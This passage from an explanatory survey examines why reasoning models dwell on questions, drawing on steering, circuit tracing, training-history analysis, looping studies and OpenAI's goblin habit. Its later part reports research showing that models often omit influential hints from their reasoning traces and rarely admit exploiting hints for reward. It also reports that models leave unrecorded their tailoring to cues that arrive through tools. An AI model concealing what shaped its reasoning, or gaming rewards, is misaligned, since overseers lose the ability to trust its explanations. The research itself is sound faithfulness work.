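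Troitskii and colleagues then tested four features on 100 mathematics problems, steering only the first 100 tokens. All four increased the median response length, by between 21% and 45%, even though three of them came from the group that suppresses "wait". Accuracy stayed near its original 81% with three features but fell to 61% with the fourth. The study did not compare these features with arbitrary directions of equal strength, so any sufficiently strong disturbance might have had the same effect.

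It is also unclear whether such features represent doubt or only words such as "wait". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that a feature can detect a cue word, and steering with it can make the model more likely to write that word, even if the feature contains no information about the reasoning. This would explain the features that produced strings of "wait". It is a weaker explanation for the features that made the model restart or digress, although all the examples of those come from one prompt.

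### Tracing a circuit

Troitskii and colleagues measured how features affected the output, but not how they affected one another. Researchers try to map those connections with circuit tracing. They replace parts of the model with an approximation built from features, run it on one prompt and draw a graph. Each node is an input token, an active feature or a possible output token, and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another. In the insurer's case, a researcher might follow the arrows back from the word "wait" to a feature for doubt about identity, then to a feature for mismatched names, and finally to the two surnames on the form. The researcher would then ablate one of these features in the original model and check whether the later ones weakened as the graph predicted.

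Anything the features fail to capture appears in the graph as unexplained error. The usual method also holds the attention pattern fixed, so the graph can show what information moved from the surname to a later token, but not why the model attended to the surname. Researchers remove weak connections to make the graph readable, though many of them together might matter. Inactive features do not appear at all, so the graph would omit a feature that normally ends a check but failed to activate, even if that failure is why the model kept reasoning.

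Dwelling adds its own difficulty because each graph explains the choice of only one token, while a trace of 3,000 tokens involves 3,000 choices. The model could have ended its reasoning at many of them. A researcher could trace a few important moments, such as each return to the policy number, and compare them with the same moments in a shorter run. Troitskii and colleagues leave building a full circuit for the behaviours they studied to future work.

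### The opening word

*Beyond the Opening* examines how one cause of long reasoning affects the later computation. Its three models, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, usually began their traces with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" tended to be much longer. The opening word could have led to different text, which in turn led to more reasoning. To test this, the researchers took the first 200 tokens of traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed only the opening word, and let the model continue.

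On grade-school problems, the smallest model wrote a further 1,461 tokens on average with the original opening and 419 when the opening was changed to "To". The 199 tokens after the opening were identical, so differences in that text can't explain the gap. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the edit hadn't simply stopped the model from solving the problems. Changing short openings to long ones had the reverse effect. Replacing the original word with "Okay" increased the same model's remaining reasoning from 48 tokens to 510. The effects were smaller in other cases. The corresponding change increased the 7-billion-parameter model's remaining reasoning from 43 tokens to 75, and on a coding test, changing a long opening to a short one reduced the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%.

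To find out how one word could still matter 200 tokens later, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities at each position in two texts that were identical except for their openings. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for about 69% to 82% of the total divergence. The model also tended to attend more to the opening word at these positions.

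The researchers then blocked attention to the opening word wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. This reduced the difference in length between traces that began with "First" and those that began with "Okay" by 51% to 96% across the three models and two sets of mathematics problems. As a control, they blocked attention to the word at every third position. The control affected more positions but reduced the difference less, so the result depends on which positions are blocked and not just on how many. This is stronger evidence than steering alone because it identifies a specific route by which the opening word affects the length of the trace.

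Another experiment kept the opening word the same but picked tokens at the sensitive positions using the probabilities from the other opening. Traces that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long when they used the probabilities for "Okay", and the reverse change shortened traces by 53% to 90%. This experiment is less informative about the mechanism because it also changes the text of the trace. Both experiments treated the sensitive positions as a group, so they do not establish which individual positions matter.

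The opening word of the trace falls on the border between context and mechanism. Like a word in the prompt, it becomes input to everything that follows, but it isn't a contextual trigger because the model samples it. The attention that sustains its influence is a mechanistic cause. Operators can choose the opening word themselves if their provider lets them write the start of the trace.

The opening word could therefore explain why runs differ, which the length probe can't do. Suppose the insurer's 450-token run began with "First" and its 3,000-token run with "Okay". The insurer could run the prompt twenty times with each opening forced and compare the average lengths, just as it would for a suspected trigger in the prompt.

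The finding also bears on planning. A model's activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so changing the first word of the trace does not change the prompt's activations. Any plan stored there was the same whether the smallest model wrote 1,461 tokens or 419. If such plans exist, a single word can largely override them. The length direction may also work partly through the opening word. When Sheng and colleagues steered towards shorter reasoning at λ = −0.2, the reported score for "Alright" fell by 0.20, while the scores for "Hmm", "Oh" and "Wait" changed by about 0.0001 or less. Steering while holding the opening word fixed would show how much of the effect depends on it.

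### Length and subject

These causes mostly affect how long a model reasons, and explain little about why it dwells on one question in particular. If the developer of the insurer's assistant steered it towards shorter reasoning, the assistant would probably write less about both the repair estimate and the policy number. Changing the opening word would probably have a similarly general effect, so neither can explain why the assistant dwelt on the policy number rather than the estimate in the same trace.

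One of Sheng and colleagues' tests connects an input to an internal state. They altered 100 everyday questions with a known attack that induces overthinking. Their probe predicted longer reasoning for the altered versions, so the attack had changed the activations before reasoning began. But the probe predicts only the number of tokens, so it can't show what the model will use them for.

To explain why the model dwelt on the policy number in particular, the developer would need to find features that respond to this problem. It could run the claim with matching and mismatched surnames, find features that differ between the two, and ablate them on the mismatched version. It would then count the tokens about the policy number separately from the rest. If only the policy-number count fell, the developer would have found a mechanistic cause of dwelling on that question, but if both counts fell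 by the same proportion, it would have found another general influence on length.

Researchers would also need to run such a test on the model in use. The steering and blocking experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families and distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Models that learned from the same outputs may share habits, including a tendency to begin with "Okay", so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be among models trained independently. The 14-billion-parameter exception shows that the same method can have opposite effects even within one family. These results can suggest what to look for in a larger commercial model, but checking requires access to its activations, so most operators would have to ask the developer.

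## Causes in the training history

Training produces the components that keep a model on a question, so a developer can also look for a cause in the training history, meaning the data or reward without which the model would not tend to dwell. Suppose the insurer's assistant starts to dwell on mismatched surnames when it moves to a new version of its model, and that the developer trained this version with an added scoring rule that penalised missed discrepancies and ignored length. Saying that the rule caused the dwelling means that a third model, trained exactly like the new one but without the rule, would not have this tendency.

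### Why developers rarely run the direct test

The direct test is to train that third model and give it the same claims. The main obstacle is the amount of computing this takes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its findings by retraining, which is equivalent to running one graphics processor for almost eight months. A large commercial model would need far more. A developer that suspects only the last stage of training can avoid much of this computing by restarting from weights it saved before that stage.

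Training also involves chance, so a single retrained model can mislead, just as a single trace can. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let the model choose its own reward after each answer. The runs produced very different models, including one that claimed human-like feelings and another that wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and self-chosen rewards probably exaggerate the spread, because a model that drifts also changes how it scores itself. The insurer's developer would still need several runs with the scoring rule and several without.

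Lee and colleagues, who compiled the textual signs of overthinking such as hedging and recomputation, came close to testing the effect of training directly. They gave the same 4-billion-parameter model further training under different ways of assigning credit. The baseline, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem, scores each attempt relative to the group, and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Their own method splits an attempt wherever the model commits to an interim answer. It adds credit to stretches that lead to a right answer, subtracts credit from stretches that lead to a wrong one, and adds less each time the model confirms a right answer again. After training with this method, the model's correct traces contained an average of 0.92 contradictions that it went on to resolve, compared with 0.47 under GRPO. The model also abandoned approaches less often.

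So the way a developer assigns credit can change how a model reflects. But the experiment doesn't show why the model reflected as it did before. A length penalty would probably shorten the insurer's traces too, whatever had made them long.

### Indirect evidence

An approach that takes less compute is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. If the model begins to dwell on mismatched surnames between two checkpoints, something in that interval probably caused it. But data, rewards and settings often change together, so the comparison may leave several possible causes.

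The developer can also audit the reward by comparing the scores of attempts at the same claim that dwelt on the surnames with those of attempts that didn't. Higher scores for the first group would mean that training had reinforced dwelling, but those attempts may have scored well because they were more careful in other ways. Searching the training data for similar passages can show that the model had examples to imitate, but not that it would have behaved differently without them.

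Some influences could escape both an audit and a search. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, from the scores that a judge with that trait gives its outputs. To isolate the part of the reward responsible, the researchers had two judges score every output. They called the mean of the two scores c and half the difference s, then trained on

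r = c + αs

With α = 1, this is the ordinary reward. With α = 0, the trait no longer passed to the model in either of the two settings tested, although s accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance. An audit that looked only for large score differences could miss an effect of that size. The effect can also be fragile. In one case, it held for the original wording of the judge's preference but not for two rewordings.

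### Influence functions

Influence functions are a way to estimate what retraining without a particular example would do. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the text the developer wants to explain, and θ is the model's final weights. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text a low probability. Each gradient, ∇L, shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on one text. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. A positive score means the model would have assigned z′ a lower probability without z in its training data.

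Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient for z′ was (2, 1). One training example has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Without H, their scores would be 2 and 1. But if the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, H⁻¹ divides the first score by four, leaving 0.5. The second example is now more influential, because changing the second weight raises the loss on the rest of the data less. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

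The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and the standard corrections for this change what the formula measures. Even an exact score would describe only the effect of removing one example. That effect may be smaller than the random variation between training runs, and the score would miss the combined effect of many examples. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, could presumably have learned to recheck its work without any particular one of its many fine-tuning examples.

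Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against retraining. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that had a given property, such as a grammatical construction. When only the model trained with those sentences learned the construction, influence functions should have identified them as influential. On average, the highest-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with model size and approximation method. The paper also cites research in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

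*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also raises the risk that a developer could choose whichever method supports the claim it wants to make. Influence scores are therefore better for suggesting which data to remove in a retraining test than for replacing the test.

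To use them on dwelling, the developer would have to choose z′ carefully. If it chose a passage about the policy number, the most influential examples might simply be about insurance. Sindlinger and colleagues use a contrast that would help. They take two nearly identical sentences, only one of which has the property, and subtract one influence from the other:

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

For the claims assistant, s⁺ could be the trace so far followed by another check of the policy number, and s⁻ the same trace followed by the closing marker. Training examples with a high ΔI would be those that favoured another check over stopping.

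### Rewards that ignore length

Zhai and colleagues attribute overthinking to the reward. Their proof treats reasoning as a series of steps. At each step the model can try to advance, write something idle such as a restatement, or stop. An attempt to advance succeeds with probability p, and the final answer is right if the model has made K successful advances by the time it stops. The training objective is

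J = P(right answer) − λ × E(number of steps)

where E means the average and λ is the price of a step. A reward for correct answers alone sets λ to zero. According to the theorem, no way of reasoning with a finite average length is then optimal. A model that stops after finitely many attempts always has some chance of having failed, and further attempts would reduce that chance at no cost.

In a small example, one success is enough, each check succeeds half the time, and the model can't tell whether a check has succeeded. After n checks, the probability of a right answer is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. If each check costs 0.01, the figures near the optimum are:

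| Checks | Probability of a right answer | Gain from the last check | Probability minus cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.9688 | 0.0313 | 0.9188 |
| 6 | 0.9844 | 0.0156 | 0.9244 |
| 7 | 0.9922 | 0.0078 | 0.9222 |

The benefit of the sixth check outweighs its penalty, but the benefit of the seventh does not, so the model should stop after six. If the penalty were a tenth as large, the model should stop after nine. With no penalty, it should never stop, because every further check has some benefit.

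The theorem holds only if the model can't detect success, a condition Zhai and colleagues don't state. Their proof compares a model that sometimes stops too early with one that continues until it has K successes. The second model always succeeds and needs at most K/p extra steps on average. In the example, a model that stopped at its first success would need only two checks on average. A finite average length can therefore be optimal for a model that can detect success, which contradicts the theorem as stated. The theorem still holds for questions on which the model can't judge its own answer.

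When training rewards only correctness, even a model that recognises it has found the answer earns the same reward whether it stops there or writes forty more idle steps. Such training would allow the redundancy that Zhai and colleagues measured without encouraging it.

### Limits of the reward explanation

In the proof, a model that reaches a right answer never abandons it, but Caldarella and colleagues found that real models sometimes do. When further reasoning tends to make a right answer wrong, a reward for correctness favours stopping. The theorem therefore can't explain dwelling that makes a model less accurate.

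Training data can cause this kind of harm even without any reward. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simplified model that learns to fit a linear equation to data by imitating a teacher's worked steps. The model then repeats the learned step more times than the teacher's examples did. With enough training examples, it continues as the teacher would, but with too few, its error may level off, build up from step to step or grow exponentially. When each problem supplies little data, adding worked steps to the training can make long reasoning worse before improving it. The model has no option to stop, so the analysis explains why extra steps damage an answer but not why a model takes them.

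Training also doesn't necessarily reach the optimum. In the example with free checks, the twentieth check raises the probability of success by about one in a million. Lee and colleagues trained with 16 attempts per problem, and no algorithm could detect so small a gain from samples of that size. Length limits also penalize long reasoning, since an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer receives no reward. The incentive to continue should therefore fade long before the reasoning becomes endless.

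The effects of training depend partly on the algorithm. GRPO divides the credit for an attempt by its length, so it penalizes each token of a long wrong attempt less than each token of a short one. If a wrong attempt has a penalty of 1, each token receives 0.002 of it in a 500-token attempt, but only 0.0002 in a 5,000-token attempt. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that a variant without this division shortens wrong responses. So even if the theorem applied to every algorithm, as Zhai and colleagues maintain, the choice of algorithm could still affect how long a model reasons.

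Zhai and colleagues recommend penalizing length, which can reduce accuracy. In one comparison, Lee and colleagues gave a bonus to short correct attempts, and accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition was 58.5%, compared with 61.8% under ordinary GRPO and 60.5% before the extra training. Some of the reasoning that the bonus discouraged was probably useful.

### Habits from pretraining

Other researchers argue that models inherit reflective behaviour from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and do not acquire it in reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues (2025) and Liu and colleagues (2025) for this view. They also cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who report that reinforcement learning amplifies what pretraining has taught. An origin in pretraining is plausible, since people often correct themselves in writing.

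Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to reconsider, or it may have made an existing habit more frequent. The model's responses grew longer during training, which is consistent with both explanations. A developer could find out which is right by sampling the base model many times and counting the passages in which it questions an earlier step. If there are any such passages, pretraining would help explain why the model reflects at all, while reinforcement learning could still explain why it reflects so much more than the base model.

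### Why some models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied an extreme form of dwelling in which a model repeats the same text over and over. They tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each model attempted every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if some 30-gram, a sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens, appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, the rates included:

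| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped 51% of the time on the hardest problems and 13% of the time on the easiest. The exception was the Phi-4 models, which looped more on easy problems because they often found the answer, then repeated that they were about to present it.

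The OpenThinker3 models learned by imitating traces from QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, but the smaller student looped in 30% of responses and QwQ-32B in only 4%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. Zhai and colleagues claim that distilled models overthink because they inherit the habit from their teachers, but inheritance alone would not explain why this student loops about seven times as often as its teacher.

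The Phi-4 results suggest that the looping came from fine-tuning. The ordinary version of Phi-4 barely looped, even under a looser definition. The reasoning version, which developers had fine-tuned on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, looped in 43% of responses. Adding a little reinforcement learning left the rate almost unchanged, at 45%. However, ordinary models also write shorter responses, so they have less opportunity to repeat themselves.

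Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which errors in learning could cause loops. In the first, the right next step is hard to identify, but restating something is easy. Suppose a teacher makes progress 70% of the time and restarts 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five possible next steps is right, it gives each a probability of 14%. Restarting still has 30%, so at temperature 0 the student restarts every time. The researchers trained a small model from scratch to find paths through a simple network with five branches, and it behaved much like this. At temperature 0 it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. When they shortened the branches, which made the right one easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

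The second way doesn't require a hard step. The researchers trained another model on paths that chose among the five branches at random. It learned the probabilities almost correctly but slightly preferred some branches, and tended to prefer the same ones each time it returned to the start. At temperature 0, it visited its most frequent branch almost 12 times on average. When the researchers retrained the model on paths that favoured branches not yet visited, it never revisited a branch. This retraining directly tested a cause in the training history, and was feasible because the model was so small.

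There is less evidence that real models loop for these reasons. On one competition problem, the researchers cut a trace from the smallest OpenThinker3 model, the student, just before its final loop. The student looped in all five continuations from that point, and its teacher in none. At a temperature of 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained an idea that would help solve the problem, compared with 1 of the student's. These results fit the first explanation, but they come from a single problem.

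Raising the temperature largely eliminated loops, because the software no longer always picked the most probable token, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than their teacher. An operator can therefore raise the temperature to get a model out of loops, but the errors remain in the weights.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of the company's own models to their training. The models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which is a recurring motif rather than a question they dwelt on. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

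References rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response from the rest of ChatGPT. The system prompt was therefore part of the explanation, as a contextual trigger.

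OpenAI then audited the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that contained those words. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI could have tested whether the word itself raised the score by replacing "goblin" with another playful word and scoring the same output again, but it reports no such test.

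The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit spread beyond it. OpenAI found that mentions of creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI proposes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured some outputs with creatures, the model produced more of them, and some of its outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search supports the proposed loop but can't establish how much those examples contributed.

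OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions increased again even though that model never had the Nerdy personality. This is good evidence that the prompt alone was not responsible.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). Users noticed the instruction after GPT-5.5's release, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction,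 so users can compare the two versions, though the comparison would measure the effect of the instruction, not of the training.

The clustering, the reward audit and the spread during training are strong evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed to the habit. OpenAI does not report a control model trained without that reward, so the size of its contribution is unknown. The published account also does not cite a circuit or feature inside the model that produces the references to creatures. OpenAI used the evidence about training to choose which reward to remove and which data to filter.

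## Reasons the model gives

Most operators can't audit a model's rewards or read its activations, but any operator can ask the model why it dwelt on a question. Suppose the insurer asks its assistant why it used 3,000 tokens on the policy number, and the assistant replies that the surnames differ and that paying the wrong person would be a serious error. That reason is sensible, but it may not be why the assistant dwelt on the question.

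### Good, operative and cited reasons

People use the word "reason" for three different things. A good reason is a consideration that makes the question worth pursuing, whether or not anyone has noticed it. An operative reason is a consideration that led the system to pursue it. A cited reason is one the system gives afterwards.

The risk of paying the wrong person is a good reason to check the policy number. But in the insurer's tests, differing surnames added little to the reasoning unless the instructions also contradicted each other. A cited reason is faithful if it helped produce the behaviour. The assistant's reply may therefore be faithful, since the surnames did matter, and still leave out the contradiction that the insurer could fix.

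Bertram Malle, a psychologist who studies how people explain behaviour, separates a person's reasons from the causal history of those reasons. Someone's reason for going back to check a lock may be that she thinks she left it open. If she thinks so because she is an anxious person, her anxiety is part of the causal history of that reason, and she need not have considered it.

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) apply a simplified version of Malle's scheme to AI in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the software misread a 20 km/h speed sign, so its internal representation is that the limit is 50. The car drives at 50 and crashes when a hidden bump throws it off the road. The debris is a representation cause, because it affected how the software represented the sign. The bump is an external cause,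 because it contributed to the crash without affecting that representation. Jacovi and colleagues argue that explanations have to allow for people's readiness to attribute mental states to AI systems, but they take no position on whether the systems have such states.

The insurer's case could have the same structure. Suppose a poor scan turned "Marsh" into "March" on one document, causing the assistant to represent the surnames as different. A generous length limit is an external cause, since it let the trace continue. The assistant's stated reason, that the surnames differ, is false, but it can still be faithful because the misreading did prompt the check. A scoring rule that penalised missed discrepancies would also be part of the causal history. It could make the model treat a one-letter difference as important without ever appearing among the model's reasons.

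Jacovi and colleagues warn that people fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. A person who is told that a model classified a cat as a carnivore because it has whiskers will assume that the whiskers in the picture were responsible, although the model may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. If it did, the person will mispredict how the model treats other pictures. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if a reasonable search finds no behaviour that contradicts the person's understanding of the system. This standard is lenient when the search is narrow. If the insurer looked only at claims with the contradictory instructions, every one would fit the theory that differing surnames are enough to cause dwelling.

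### Where a stated reason comes from

A reason can come from the reasoning trace, from the model's answer to a later question, or from an observer who interprets what the model wrote. A doubt in the trace can prompt more checking, but a reply to "Why did you dwell on that?" comes too late to have contributed to the dwelling. The model may also be unable to consult its trace when it replies, because some services remove earlier traces from the conversation before the next turn. It would then have to explain its reasoning from the final answer and a question that assumes it dwelt on something.

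An observer may also give a reason that the model never wrote, for example that the assistant suspected fraud. The observer could be right, but the reason is a hypothesis about the trace and needs its own test.

### Testing a trace with hints

The most common test of faithfulness uses a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, they treat the cue as an influence and check whether the trace acknowledges it:

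faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the cue ÷ all influenced answers

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested six kinds of hint to see whether models would acknowledge using them. When a hint influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

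Young (2026) summarises those results in *Lie to Me* and reports a similar test of 12 open-weight models. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the variation. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. It was only 35.5% when models were told they had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, compared with 79.4% when they were given an answer supposedly taken from a key without authorisation.

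DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. The increase could have come from Young's more explicit hints, the broader criterion for acknowledgement, or possible changes in the model, so it doesn't show that the model became more candid. The judging method also has a large effect. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, the main judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and the second method in 97.3%. A trace that mentions the professor but argues for C on other grounds could count as acknowledgement under one method and not the other.

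Some of the omissions may also be correct, because an answer can match the hint without being influenced by what it says. Adding any sentence to a question can change a model's answer, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint by coincidence.

Operators who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 cases in which a model's answer matched a misleading hint. Both the trace and the answer contained a relevant keyword in 32.4% of cases, only the trace did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The search probably overstates how often the traces acknowledged the hint, because its keywords included common words such as "consistent" and "pattern", which long traces may contain for other reasons. But for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the traces and none of the 819 answers contained a keyword, and accidental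 matches are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### Cues that arrive through tools

An insurer's assistant gets much of its information from documents and tools, while most hint tests put the cue in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open-weight models' responses to the same text in the user's message and in the result of a tool call. The models had up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The text revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning. In some cases a summary stated the preference, and in others it had to be inferred from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

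The researchers looked for more than a mention of the cue. They asked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. If F is the share of answers that match the preference, and V is the share of those whose traces record the decision, the share of unrecorded cases is

U = F × (1 − V)

U is the share of all answers that match but whose traces don't record the decision. If half the answers match and 60% of their traces record the decision, then U = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. For every model, U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came through a tool.

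These differences may partly reflect how strongly the cues influenced the models. Each question had two sides, and the study cued both equally often, so a model that ignored the cues could still match them about half the time. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but some matches could still be coincidental. If cues from tools had less influence, a larger share of those matches would be coincidental, and fewer traces could record a decision to follow the cue.

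Instructing models to attribute information to its source and state how it shaped the answer had mixed results. The gap in unrecorded cases between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mainly because unrecorded cases became more common for user messages, so the traces did not improve.

### What a hint test can show about dwelling

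A trace that omits an influential hint is incomplete, but the reasons it does give may still have had an effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an argument by Zaman and Srivastava (2026) that a model may leave out an influential cue because its computation budget is limited. This is a fair objection to calling every such trace unfaithful, but it is little help to an operator who needs to find the omitted cause.

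Hint tests also examine why a model chose an answer, while the insurer wants to know why the model's reasoning was long. The insurer could adapt the test by counting how many traces from its 20 runs with the contradictory instructions mention the contradiction. The insurer already knows that the contradiction lengthens the reasoning, so a complete trace would mention it. If only 3 of the 20 traces did, the insurer would know not to rely on traces to find this kind of trigger. Some causes of long reasoning, such as a trace's opening word, are unlikely to appear in any stated reason.

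### Replacing a sentence

A trace might mention the right consideration and still have no effect on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness by the route that information takes. If P is the prompt, C the trace and A the answer, the prompt should influence the answer through the trace, with no shortcut around it. One condition is that

I(A; P | C) ≈ 0

This means the prompt adds almost no information about the answer for someone who already has the trace. But a trace with a made-up argument for option C could meet this condition, as long as the argument determined the answer. So a trace that meets the condition carries the influence but may not describe it correctly.

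In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how individual sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and chose 10 mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original sentence, and compared the final answers that followed with those reached when the original was in place.

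Their measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, grows as two sets of probabilities differ more:

importance = Σ q(a) ln[q(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a with the original sentence, and q(a) is its probability with a different sentence. Suppose that with the original sentence, 90% of continuations give 19 and 10% give 20, but replacing the sentence changes the split to 40% and 60%. The importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75.

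On average, the sentences that mattered most set out a plan or managed uncertainty, for example by backtracking. Sentences containing calculations mattered less, because an earlier plan had often made them inevitable. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In the thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence would not have revealed the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

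Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads, which they call receiver heads, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences used for planning, managing uncertainty or checking earlier work. Disabling receiver heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. However, the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences (rank correlation 0.22), and its position in the trace also influenced the attention scores.

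For dwelling, their measure of how one sentence affects a later one is more useful than the effect on the answer. It is the probability that the later sentence appears when the earlier one is present, minus the probability that it appears when the earlier one is replaced. Suppose the assistant writes that the policy may belong to someone else, and returns to the policy number in 80 of 100 continuations. If it returns in only 30 of 100 after a different sentence, the difference is 0.5, which is good evidence that the written doubt contributed to the return. This wouldn't show what prompted the doubt, and the sentence could cause pages of checking even if it is wrong about why the doubt arose.

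### An observer's reading of the trace

The important sentences can be hard to recognise by reading them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) gives an example from a geometry trace, where two sentences each suggest that the model may have made an error. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other led it to discover a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

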